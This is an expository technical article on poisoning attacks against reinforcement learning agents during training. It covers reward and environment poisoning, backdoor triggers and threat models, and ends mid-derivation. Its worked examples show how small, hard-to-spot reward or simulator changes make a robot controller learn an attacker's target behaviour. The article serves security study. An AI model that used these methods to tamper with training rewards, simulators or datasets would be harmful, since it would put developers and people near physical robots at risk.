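# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents during training and their physical consequences

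## How a learned controller is trained and connected to motors

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program called the agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher scores over time. Engineers use the method to make legged robots walk, turn objects in robotic hands and fly racing drones. An adversarial attack during training, usually called poisoning, alters the scores, the simulated physics or the recorded data that the agent learns from, so that it learns something its developers did not intend. The idea comes from computer security, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first poisoning attacks to work on computer-worm detection in 2006 and spam filtering in 2008. A poisoned controller moves a machine, and the damage it can do depends on the steps between an altered number in training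 and the movement of a joint.

### A one-joint example

The standard model of a learning task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states the system can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count.

A simple example is an arm with a single joint, whose task is to hold its forearm level. To keep the arithmetic simple, the arm has only two states, low and level, and two actions, lift and hold. Lifting a low arm makes it level with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it low. Holding keeps the arm where it is, and lifting a level arm changes nothing. The reward is 1 after each step that ends with the arm level, and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. A sensible policy here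 is to lift when the arm is low and hold when it is level.

The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards to come:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a tenth. An arm that stays level forever collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$.

A Q-value is the return to expect from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give it in its recursive form, the Bellman equation:

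$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\,\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the policy $\pi$ takes there. For the arm in the low position, lifting has a Q-value $x$ that satisfies $x = 0.8\,(1 + 0.9 \times 10) + 0.2\,(0.9x)$, so $x$ is about 9.76. Holding for one step and lifting afterwards is worth 0.9 times that, about 8.78. The arm should lift, by a margin of roughly 1. That margin comes entirely from the rewards and the transition probabilities, so anyone who can shift either of them far enough to reverse the order can change which action the arm learns.

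A real agent does not start with these numbers. Some algorithms train a neural network to predict Q-values. They reduce the difference between each prediction and a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted prediction for the next state. Other algorithms directly adjust the weights of a policy network to raise the expected return. Wu and colleagues point out that this second approach suits continuous actions. Joints need such actions because an angle can take any value in a range. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the most common algorithm of this type in robot work. Whichever algorithm the developers pick, the agent has no independent knowledge of what they wanted, so it learns the wrong task if the rewards describe the wrong one.

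### One control step, from sensor to joint

A physical robot acts on partial, noisy sensor readings rather than the full state, which makes its task a partially observable MDP. The legged robot in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) is a typical example. Its policy receives the position and velocity of every joint, the body's rate of rotation from an inertial sensor, the direction of gravity, a three-number velocity command from the operator, and the robot's previous action. A small network with three hidden layers of 128 units turns these inputs into twelve numbers, one for each motorised joint, 50 times a second.

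The twelve numbers are target angles, and something still has to convert them into force. In most robots of this kind the policy's raw output $a$ is an offset from a reference posture $q_0$, which gives a desired position $q_{\text{des}} = q_0 + a$. A low-level controller then computes a torque. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, write the usual rule, known as proportional-derivative (PD) control, in this form:

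$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{des}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

$q$ is the measured joint angle, $\dot q$ its speed and $\tau$ the torque. The first term acts like a spring with stiffness $K_p$, pulling the joint towards the target, and the second acts like a damper with coefficient $K_d$, resisting motion. Suppose $K_p$ is 40 newton-metres per radian and $K_d$ is 1 newton-metre-second per radian. If the joint is at 0.5 radians and moving at 2 radians per second towards a target of 0.8 radians, the spring term contributes 12 newton-metres and the damper subtracts 2, so the commanded torque is 10 newton-metres. A motor driver converts that command into current, the joint moves, and the sensors measure its new position.

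The PD loop runs much faster than the policy. On the bicycle robot in *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy acts at 50 hertz, while the PD controller runs at 200 hertz in simulation and 8,000 hertz on the real robot, so each action sets the target for 160 successive torque calculations on the real robot. The policy's target for the rear wheel is a speed rather than an angle, because the wheel can turn without limit. The robot's designers also changed the gains with the task, using the stiffest joints and the least damping where the robot had to follow a reference motion closely.

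Muraccioli and colleagues observe that the policy trains with the PD controller in the loop and adapts to it, so the two form one system, and the policy's effective output is the torque rather than the angle it specifies. Two robots that receive identical targets but have different gains will push with different force. The formula also contains no test of whether a target is sensible. It pulls towards harmful and useful targets alike, and pulls harder the further away the target is. An attacker who has changed the policy therefore needs no access to the motors, although motor limits and protective electronics may still reduce the command.

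### Why training happens in simulation

Learning by trial and error takes an enormous number of trials. The developers of the legged robot above ran 4,096 simulated copies in parallel and collected 1.966 billion samples. At 50 samples a second, one physical robot would have to walk nonstop for about fifteen months to collect as many, and every early fall would happen on real hardware. Even far smaller datasets take a long time to collect on physical robots. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reports that the RT-1 project needed 13 robots and 17 months to record roughly 130,000 demonstrations. By contrast, it reports that a team using thousands of simulated robots on one graphics processor trained the four-legged ANYmal to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty.

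A simulator also provides information that the robot will not have. The legged-robot developers trained a second network, the critic, to estimate returns, and gave it the body's exact forward speed from the simulator. Rewards can use this kind of privileged information too, such as an exact record of collisions.

Sim-to-real transfer means running on a physical machine a policy that learned in simulation. The difficulty is that no simulator is exact. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, sort the mismatches into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. Real contacts stick and slip in ways that simplified models miss, batteries sag under load, and motors lag behind commands that most simulators carry out instantly. A policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting such errors, and then fail on the robot, sometimes dangerously. Aljalbout and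 colleagues measure the result as a performance gap, the absolute difference between the policy's expected return in simulation and in reality:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left|\,J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\,\right|$$

Engineers attack the gap from two sides. They make the simulator more accurate, by measuring the robot's physical parameters or by training a network to imitate its motors. They also make the policy tolerant of the errors that remain, most often by domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics and appearance during training. In symbols, the policy maximises an average over many simulators,

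$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[\,J_\xi(\pi)\,\right]$$

where $\xi$ is one random draw of settings such as mass, friction and delay, and $p$ is the range the engineers chose. He and Xu trace the method from a 2017 object detector, which located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres after training on nothing but synthetic images, to robots that push objects or reorient them in the hand. It has limits. In 2018 a team working on a four-legged robot found that randomising the dynamics was not enough by itself, and that they first had to improve their model of the motors. Engineers still set the ranges largely by experience.

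Engineers usually then test the policy on the real robot, adjust the simulator and train again. This process is good at finding ordinary mistakes but seems much weaker as a security check. Every simulator is somewhat inaccurate, so deliberate tampering could be mistaken for ordinary simulator error. The gap between simulated and real performance is also measured only in the situations tested, so it is little help in detecting a behaviour that appears only with a particular input.

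### Attacks on training and attacks on a finished policy

Poisoning means altering the signals or data an agent learns from so that it learns a different policy. Much of the literature on adversarial attacks instead concerns policies that have already been trained. For example, in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the attacker adds small disturbances to a trained policy's observations to lower its total reward.

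An attacker can target the motors in the same way. In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) trained two simulated robots to walk, then scaled the torque signals at their joints by fixed amounts. The four-legged robot earned much less reward and tended to fall. The two-legged robot walked about as well as before, perhaps because it had fallen so often in training that it had learned to recover. Otomo and colleagues propose the method mainly for diagnosing weak joints, since a worn or badly modelled motor could produce the same disturbance.

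In these cases the policy stays intact, and the robot returns to its trained behaviour if the disturbance stops. Poisoning changes the policy's weights, so the effect persists after the attacker has gone and is present in every copy the developers install. The sensors and motors then work correctly, and the fault is in the policy's choice of action. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants the behaviour during training and triggers it when the robot is in use. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data.

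Poisoning is also harder to carry out. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) focuses on deployed agents partly because interfering with training is not always feasible. That is a fair objection, and its weight depends on what access an attacker has.

### Four questions about the attacker

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, can see and can change. Results on poisoning mean little without one, because an attack that succeeds under one set of assumptions may be impossible under another. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) organises its threat model by goal, knowledge and capability. For poisoning, it helps to split capability in two, which makes four questions.

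In *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021) identify rewards, observations and action commands as the three signals between agent and environment that an attacker might change. Wu and colleagues add the environment's dynamics and the policy itself as targets. The ability to read a signal is separate from the ability to change it, so an attacker might see every reward without being able to alter any, or might not see the rewards at all.

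A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the learning algorithm and the policy's weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the internals, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Demontis and colleagues regard full knowledge as often unrealistic but still worth assuming in a test, because it shows how bad the worst case could be. An attacker with partial knowledge can sometimes train a stand-in agent and use it to plan the attack.

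Two common measures describe how much an attacker can change. The poisoning rate is the share of training steps or data that the attacker alters, and the attack cost is the total size of the alterations. Attacks with different poisoning rates can have the same cost, since a few large changes may add up to as much as many tiny ones. A low poisoning rate can also mean many altered steps. In a run of 1.966 billion samples, altering one step in a thousand changes almost two million steps.

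An attacker's simplest aim is to stop the agent from learning its task. A more demanding aim is to make it learn a target policy, a specific behaviour that the attacker has chosen. Demontis and colleagues distinguish target policies that apply everywhere from those that apply only in certain situations, such as one that makes a car go astray only when it encounters a yellow car. The second kind is harder to notice because the agent does its job properly the rest of the time.

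### Where access could arise

Developers of a robot policy rarely build every part of the training system themselves. Four places stand out.

- Rewards. Usually a piece of the developers' own code computes them from the state of the simulated robot, so altering them directly means getting into that code or its output. He and Xu describe recent systems in which a language model writes the reward function, which adds another supplier to the chain.
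- The simulator. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, consider a developer who releases a simulator with altered behaviour. Widely used simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet take in actions and return states, while the user's own code works out the reward, so this attacker can neither read nor write rewards. The altered states still feed the reward calculation, though, and so affect it indirectly.
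- Stored data. Many algorithms keep past experience in a buffer and learn from it repeatedly, and offline reinforcement learning uses nothing except recorded data. Tampering with a buffer during training generally takes malicious software on the victim's machine, as Rathbun and colleagues note. A shared dataset is a different matter. He and Xu cite two robot collections of about a million trajectories each, and anyone who contributes to such a pool has a small amount of write access by design.
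- Outsourced training. A cloud provider or contractor that runs the training may control all of the above, along with the source code and the finished weights. NIST singles out outsourcing as a setting in which control of the source code makes backdoors possible, and it counts third-party libraries as part of that code.

The main distinction in *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) is between attackers who control the training process and those who can only contribute bad data. Rathbun and colleagues argue that earlier backdoor research relied too heavily on the first kind, giving the attacker complete control of the training system or direct access to the training machine's memory. Such an attacker could often replace the policy outright, so experiments are more informative when they give the attacker less power: to make a bounded change to the rewards, to control a simulator without seeing the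 task, or to alter a small share of someone else's dataset.

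## How altered rewards change what a controller learns

An attacker who wants the one-joint arm to stay low must reverse the order of its two Q-values. Reward poisoning does this by changing only the rewards, not the sensors or the simulated physics.

An attacker with a target policy needs the target action to have the highest Q-value in every state. Many sets of altered rewards would achieve this, and smaller changes are harder to notice. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, therefore treat the attack as an optimisation problem:

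$$\min_{r}\ \|r-r^0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ \ge\ Q(s,a)+\varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every other action } a$$

Here $r^0$ is the list of original rewards, $r$ the altered list, $\pi^\dagger$ the target policy and $\varepsilon$ a small positive margin that rules out ties. The expression on the left is the attack cost, which can be the sum of the absolute changes, the largest single change, or the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Ma and colleagues mostly use the Euclidean norm.

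In one attack, the victim learns from a fixed set of records, each of which lists a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It estimates the transition probabilities and average rewards from these records, then computes the best policy for the estimated task. The attacker has seen every record and knows the victim's learning method, but can rewrite only the rewards.

### A two-state example

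The smallest example in Ma and colleagues has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Staying earns 1, moving earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that always stays earns a discounted total of 10, so staying has a Q-value of 10 in both states. Moving once and then staying is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. From one record for each of the four state-action pairs, the learner correctly learns to always stay.

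The attacker wants the controller to move every time, with a margin of 1. The smallest change that achieves this swaps the rewards, so that staying earns 0 and moving earns 1. This also swaps the two Q-values. Each of the four rewards changes by 1, so the Euclidean norm of the changes is $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$.

No smaller change to the rewards would work. In each state, moving starts 1 behind and must finish 1 ahead. Adding the margins for the two states cancels the terms for future value and leaves only the four rewards. These must therefore change by at least 4 in total, and four equal changes have the smallest Euclidean size.

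Developers also change rewards for good reasons. In reward shaping, they add a term to each reward to help the agent learn faster:

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

The function $\phi$ assigns a number to each state, usually a guess at how promising it is. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for the starting state's, which no action can change. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy remains the same. Ma and colleagues applied shaping to the same four records, with $\phi$ equal to 10 in both states.

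| Rewards | Reward for staying | Reward for moving | Q-value of staying | Q-value of moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Poisoned | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Shaped | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Shaping also changes each of the four rewards by 1, so its Euclidean size is also 2. The learned policy is still to stay, and the Q-values reach their final values after one round of calculation. So the size of a reward change is a poor guide to its effect. A developer who finds that someone has edited the rewards has to work out whether the edit changes the ranking of the actions.

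### A vehicle sent to the wrong place

Ma and colleagues also attacked a controller for a simulated vehicle. The controller was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard design for systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, plus random noise. It minimises a loss that is quadratic in the state and the control. For the vehicle, the loss penalised distance from the destination, speed and the use of force. Under these assumptions engineers can compute the best policy exactly, and it has a simple form:

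$$a = K s + k$$

The state $s$ holds the vehicle's position and velocity in two dimensions, and the action $a$ is the force applied to it. The matrix $K$ works much like the proportional and derivative gains of a PD controller, and $k$ is a constant force.

The researchers generated training data by applying random forces to the vehicle for 400 steps. A learner trained on the unaltered data drove the vehicle to the origin. The attacker wanted it to stop one unit away, near the point (0, 1), and achieved this with changes to the rewards that had a total size of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. A typical reward of about 5.6 therefore changed by about 0.04.

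The learned numbers explain what happened. The matrix $K$ was the same as before to two decimal places. Only the constant push changed, from almost zero to 1.35 in the second direction. Leaving out some very small terms, the force in that direction became

$$a_y = -1.35\,y - 2.42\,v_y + 1.35$$

which is zero when the vehicle stands still at $y = 1$. The poisoned vehicle steers and brakes exactly as the clean one does, and it settles in the wrong place. An engineer who judged it by how smoothly it moved would probably find no fault.

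This was a favourable case for the attacker, who had all the data and knew exactly how the learner would use it. The vehicle was also a point mass with simple friction. But the LQR form limits which policies an attacker can teach. The target policy has to be linear and the best policy for some quadratic loss, so no set of rewards could have taught this controller to swerve in one small area and drive normally everywhere else.

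For tabular learners, which store a separate value for each state and action, Ma and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on how much an attacker must change the rewards. Both bounds are proportional to the sum of the margin and the target policy's worst shortfall, which is the largest amount by which another action's Q-value exceeds the target action's in any state. An attacker can therefore teach a policy that is nearly as good as the best one by making only small changes. In a small maze with two exits, for instance, changes of size 0.38 to rewards of size 11.09 sent the agent to the more distant exit.

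The effect of more data depends on how one measures the size of the reward changes the attacker must make. The learner averages all the rewards recorded for the same state and action, so the attacker has to shift the whole average. The upper bound on the sum of the absolute changes grows in proportion to the number of records, and the bound on their Euclidean size grows with its square root. The bound on the largest single change does not grow. These bounds are loose. In the two-state example, they place the size of the changes between 0.1 and 3.8, and the true figure is 2.

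### Attacks that adapt to the learner

An agent that learns by acting receives its rewards one at a time, so the attacker has to decide on each change as training proceeds. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, studied this case for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values and updates one entry after each step. Their attacker can raise or lower each reward by up to a fixed limit. They measured how many steps passed before the agent adopted the target policy for good, rather than the total size of the changes.

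The running example is a row of five positions with a wall at the left end and a goal at the right. Each move lowers the agent's total reward by 0.1, and reaching the goal adds 1. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is at the left end.

With a discount factor of 0.9, heading right from the left end is worth about 0.385. Walking into the wall wastes a move and leaves the agent where it was, so it is worth $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.385$, or about 0.247. The attacker has to overcome the difference of about 0.139. Changing the reward by at most $\Delta$ per step can move a Q-value by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $10\Delta$ here. By raising one action's Q-value and lowering the other's, the attacker can close a gap of at most $20\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is below 0.0069, the attack must fail, and the agent eventually learns the right policy.

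Zhang and colleagues also proved that an attack exists whenever the limit is above 0.132. Their proofs don't settle whether one exists between the lower threshold and 0.132, but their attacks still worked at a limit of 0.1. The calculation also suggests that tasks are harder to attack when the best action is far better than the alternatives, because the attacker has to change the rewards more.

Some of the attacks always change the reward in the same way for a given state and action. In adaptive attacks, the attacker also reads the agent's current Q-values before choosing a change. During 100,000 steps, a non-adaptive attack with a limit of 0.2 left the agent off the target policy for about 9,430 steps. With an adaptive attack, the figure was about 30 steps, and with a version that the researchers improved using deep reinforcement learning, it was 13.

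Those figures exaggerate the benefit of adapting, because the adaptive attacks had a limit of 1, five times higher than the non-adaptive attacks had. At a limit of 0.1, they did no better than the others. The comparison is fairer for rows of 3 to 12 positions, where every attack had a limit of 2. As the rows got longer, the time needed grew roughly exponentially for the non-adaptive attacks, but only in proportion to the length for the adaptive ones.

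The difference comes from exploration. A non-adaptive attacker has to wait for the agent's random actions to bring it to the states that matter, which can take a very long time in a large task. An adaptive attacker can use rewards to steer the agent there sooner. Zhang and colleagues could guarantee this advantage only when the attacker cares about a small number of states. The attacker also needs to read the agent's Q-values throughout training, which is possible for a contractor running the training but not for someone who only supplies feedback. A reward change of 1 is ten times the penalty for a normal move in this task, so even a simple check on the range of rewards might catch it.

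### Deep reinforcement learning

These calculations do not carry over directly to a walking robot, because its states and actions are continuous and cannot all be listed in a table. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) tests whether reward poisoning still works in continuous tasks like this. The attacker sees each state, action and reward and can change the reward on a limited share of steps, but does not know the learning algorithm or the physics of the task.

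The attacker's aim was only to make the agent perform badly. In one method, the attacker lowered the reward whenever the agent picked certain actions, so that it would learn to avoid them. This required few changes, because once the agent avoided those actions, the attacker rarely had to alter a reward. The researchers compared this method with changing rewards at random moments.

One test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot in MuJoCo that earns reward by hopping forward, with scores from 0 to about 4,000. Two common algorithms of the time, TD3 and SAC, each reached about 3,500 without an attack. Each figure below is the best score any policy achieved during training, averaged over ten runs.

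| Share of steps altered | TD3, penalised actions | SAC, penalised actions | TD3, random moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,845 | 3,335 | 3,524 |
| 1% | 159 | 2,220 | 3,482 |
| 2% | 23 | 55 | 3,021 |

Altering 1% of the rewards, at steps the attacker chose, kept TD3 from learning to hop properly, while altering the same number at random steps had almost no effect. Reversing the sign of every reward until the 1% ran out was not much more effective, and left TD3 with a score of 3,157. The damage depended on which steps the attacker chose, so it is hard to predict from the poisoning rate alone.

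These results are now mainly of historical interest. Each run lasted 600,000 steps, about a three-thousandth of the training used for the legged robot described earlier. Individual changes to the reward were several times larger than the normal spread of rewards per step. Results also varied widely. SAC averaged 2,220 but differed greatly between runs, and the attacks failed against one algorithm in a lunar-landing task. Xu and colleagues state that their methods cannot make an agent learn a target policy.

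Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented an attack that steers an agent towards a target policy. The further the agent's action is from the target action, the more the attacker lowers the reward. The attacker changes nothing when the two match, so the changes shrink as the agent adopts the target policy. The attacker in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts without any knowledge of the task and poisons a series of unknown learners almost as efficiently as a fully informed attacker would. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attacked deep learners that train on recorded data by making good policies look bad and bad ones look good.

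Xu and Singh had to assume that the agent can learn well from the altered rewards and that the target policy is the best one under them. The second assumption is easy to satisfy with unlimited penalties but can fail when there is a limit on the rewards.

### Tasks that resist reward poisoning

A successful attack makes the agent take the target actions almost all the time. If the attacker changes the rewards for those actions, it therefore has to pay at almost every step, for as long as training lasts. A cheap attack leaves them alone and only makes the other actions look worse. The agent then tries those actions less and less often, and the total cost grows more slowly than training time. If the cost grows with the square root of the number of episodes, for example, training for a hundred times as long makes the attack only ten times as expensive. (An episode is one attempt at the task from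 start to finish.)

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a small task in which no attack of this kind can succeed with only a little tampering. The task has two states, two actions and two steps per episode, and all rewards must lie between 0 and 1. Staying in the first state earns 0.25, staying in the second earns 0.6, and switching between them earns 1. The attacker wants the agent always to stay in its current state.

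From the first state, staying twice earns 0.5. The attacker cannot reduce the reward for switching below 0, and it does not change the 0.6 reward for staying in the second state because staying is a target action. Switching and then staying therefore earns at least 0.6, so the agent will prefer to switch.

Without the lower limit, the attacker could make switching earn −0.2. The alternative would then be worth 0.4, less than the 0.5 from staying. Rangi and colleagues proved that when rewards have no limits, an attacker can always teach the target policy with total tampering that grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. They also showed that an attacker who can also replace the agent's actions, and so change which state comes next, can succeed even when rewards are limited.

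Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, turned this kind of example into a general test. It applies to linear MDPs, in which a list of numbers called features describes each combination of state and action, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear functions of those features. The test looks for the altered rewards that give the target policy the largest possible lead over its closest rival:

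$$\varepsilon^* = \max_{\text{altered rewards}}\ \min_{s,\,a}\ \left[\,Q^\dagger(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) - Q^\dagger(s,a)\,\right]$$

$Q^\dagger$ is the Q-value under the altered rewards. The minimum covers every state that the target policy visits and every action other than the target action. The attacker must leave the rewards for target actions unchanged and keep the parameters of the altered rewards below a size limit.

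If $\varepsilon^*$ is positive, the attacker can teach the target policy to any no-regret learner, meaning one that follows a policy other than the best in a shrinking share of episodes, and the total alteration to the rewards grows more slowly than training time. If $\varepsilon^*$ is zero or negative, at least one standard algorithm with no special protection withstands every attack within that limit. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call such a task intrinsically robust. The term is slightly too strong, because the proof covers one particular algorithm and a different learner might still be vulnerable.

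For the task with two states and two steps, the test gives 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also derive a formula for the setting that Zhang and colleagues studied. Its value becomes positive once the limit on each change exceeds Zhang and colleagues' upper threshold. A positive value seems to guarantee that an attack can work, but attacks can also work when the value is negative. On the row of five positions, they worked at a limit of 0.1, although the formula is negative below 0.132.

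### Why any policy was feasible in 2019

This seems to contradict a theorem by Ma and colleagues, who proved that an attacker can teach a tabular learner any target policy. They assign every target action a Q-value of $\varepsilon$ and every other action a Q-value of 0, then use the Bellman equation to find the rewards that would produce these values. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the rewards are $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ for the target actions and $-\gamma\varepsilon$ for the rest. For example, a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin $\varepsilon$ of 1 give rewards of 0.1 and −0.9. Such rewards always exist, so the attack is always feasible.

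Both results are correct because they rest on different definitions of "feasible." Ma and colleagues let the attacker change any reward, including those for the target actions, and count the attack as feasible however large the total change. In the task with two states and two steps, such an attacker could reduce the reward for switching to 0 and raise the reward for staying in the first state from 0.25 to 0.35. Staying twice would then earn 0.7, which is more than 0.6, and every reward would still lie between 0 and 1. But the attacker would have to add 0.2 in every episode that starts in the first state, even after the agent had adopted the target policy. Over 10,000 such episodes, these additions would total 2,000, and the total would keep growing in proportion to training time, so the attack fails under the 2026 definition.

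When an agent learns by acting, a successful attack leads it to take more of the steps whose rewards the attacker has to alter. This problem does not appear with a fixed dataset, because the attacker alters each targeted record only once and the agent's later behaviour adds no new records.

The structure of the task also affects how freely an attacker can alter rewards. In a table, every combination of state and action has its own reward, so the attacker can change one without affecting the others. In a linear MDP, combinations with similar features must have similar rewards. If a rival action's features are an exact mixture of the target actions' features, the target actions' rewards determine the rival's reward, and the attacker cannot make the rival look worse. The 2019 vehicle had a broadly similar restriction because its controller could learn only linear policies.

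If an attack has to keep altering rewards throughout a robot's training, how much that hinders the attacker depends on their access. An attacker who has secretly replaced the reward code can change every reward for the whole run with no extra effort. The need for continued changes matters more to an attacker who has to submit each false reward separately, or who faces a monitor that adds up the discrepancies.

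### Tests of the 2026 result, and its limits

Real control tasks are not linear MDPs, so to test their theory, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used an algorithm that learns features under which a task is approximately linear. They then computed $\varepsilon^*$ for the linear approximations of four simulated tasks, each with a target policy that defeats the task's purpose. Under these policies, Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, runs backwards, and the car in Mountain Car climbs the wrong hill. A pendulum stays out sideways instead of upright, and the agent in FrozenLake, a small grid, misses its goal.

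For each task, they collected 100 approximations that the test labelled attackable and 100 that it labelled robust, then attacked a learner in each one for up to 20,000 episodes.

| Task | Labelled attackable: agent adopted the target behaviour | Labelled robust: agent did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 98% | 93% |

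The cost of the attack also behaved largely as the theory predicts. It levelled off in every case labelled attackable and did not level off in 92% to 100% of the cases labelled robust. The predictions are much better than chance, but the attacker still got the target behaviour in 7% to 12% of the cases labelled robust, which is a high failure rate for anyone relying on the label for safety.

The criteria for a successful attack were also loose. Half-Cheetah counted as running backwards if its average velocity was negative, however badly it moved. In FrozenLake, an attack counted as successful whenever the agent missed the goal, even if the agent had failed to learn anything. These measures can show that an attack disrupted training, but they are weaker evidence that the agent learned the target policy.

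A more basic difficulty is that the same task, Half-Cheetah, received both labels, attackable and robust. The feature-learning algorithm gives a different result on each run, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues stopped it early and adjusted its settings until they had enough approximations of each type. The label therefore applies to a particular set of learned features rather than to Half-Cheetah itself, and they accept that it may guarantee nothing about the original task.

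In tests on artificial tasks that really were linear, errors in the transition probabilities never changed the label. Errors in the rewards rarely mattered when $\varepsilon^*$ was clearly positive or clearly negative, but for values within 0.1 of zero, agreement fell from 98% to 60% at the highest noise level. Even small errors in the features often reversed the label. This is the most serious limitation for robots, because their developers would have to learn the features from data and could not check them against a correct set.

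## How altered environments and recorded data change what a controller learns

A reward defines which outcomes are good, but the agent has to learn from experience which actions lead to them. If that experience is false, the agent can learn the wrong policy even when its reward is correct.

Suppose someone alters the one-joint arm's simulator so that lifting a low arm raises it with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8, and holding a low arm, which should leave it where it is, raises it with probability 0.5. The rewards stay the same. In the low position, holding has a Q-value of about 9.09 and lifting about 8.91, so the agent learns to hold. On the real arm, holding does nothing, so an arm that starts low stays low and earns 0. A developer who checked the reward code would find no fault in it. The learning algorithm also worked properly, since it found the best policy for the altered simulator.

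An attacker who changes only the dynamics can alter how often each action leads to each state, but not the rewards for those states. Reward poisoning does not have this limit. If the attacker could only make lifting less reliable, for example, the agent would still learn to lift, because even a 1% chance of raising the arm is better than none.

### When poisoning the dynamics can work

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, worked out conditions under which this limit does not stop the attacker. Their agent does not discount later rewards. It maximises its long-run average reward per step, which suits tasks with no natural end:

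$$\rho^\pi = \sum_s \mu^\pi(s)\, R(s,\pi(s))$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $\mu^\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. Every policy must keep returning to every state. The attacker knows the true rewards and transition probabilities but not the learning algorithm, and wants the target policy to earn at least $\varepsilon$ more per step than any other policy. The researchers measure the size of the attack by adding up the changes in the next-state probabilities for each state and action, then taking a norm of these totals.

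Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only has to make the target policy beat the policies that differ from it in a single state. With two actions and 100 states, that means 100 comparisons instead of the roughly $10^{30}$ needed to check every alternative.

If the attacker changes only the rewards, the time shares $\mu$ stay fixed, and a standard optimisation method finds the smallest change that works. A solution always exists, as in Ma and colleagues' attacks. Changing the transitions also changes the time shares, so the problem is much harder and sometimes has no solution. For example, if every state and action earns the same reward, all policies earn the same average whatever the transitions are, so the attacker can't make one policy better than the others by changing the transitions.

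An attack on the transitions is guaranteed to exist if every rival action either trails the target action by enough already or satisfies

$$\beta(s,a) = R(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) - R(s,a) + B(s) - V_{\min} - \delta\,\text{sp}(V) \ \ge\ \varepsilon\,(1+D)$$

$V(s)$ is how much the target policy gains in total, relative to its average, by starting from state $s$. $B(s)$ is the expected value of $V$ after one target action, $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state, and $\text{sp}(V)$ is the gap between the best and worst states. The left side is roughly the lead that the target action would have if the rival action almost always led to the worst state. The rival action can't always lead there because the attacker may not cut any transition probability below a fraction $\delta$ of its original size. The right side is a lead large enough to secure the margin $\varepsilon$, where $D$ is the longest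 average time that the target policy takes to get from one state to another. An attack may still exist when the condition fails.

The cost has bounds on both sides:

$$\frac{\delta\,\alpha}{2\,\|V\|_\infty}\,\|\chi_0\|_\infty \ \le\ \|\hat P - P\|_p \ \le\ 2\,\|\Lambda\|_p, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{\chi_0 + \varepsilon(1+D)}{\chi_0 + \beta}$$

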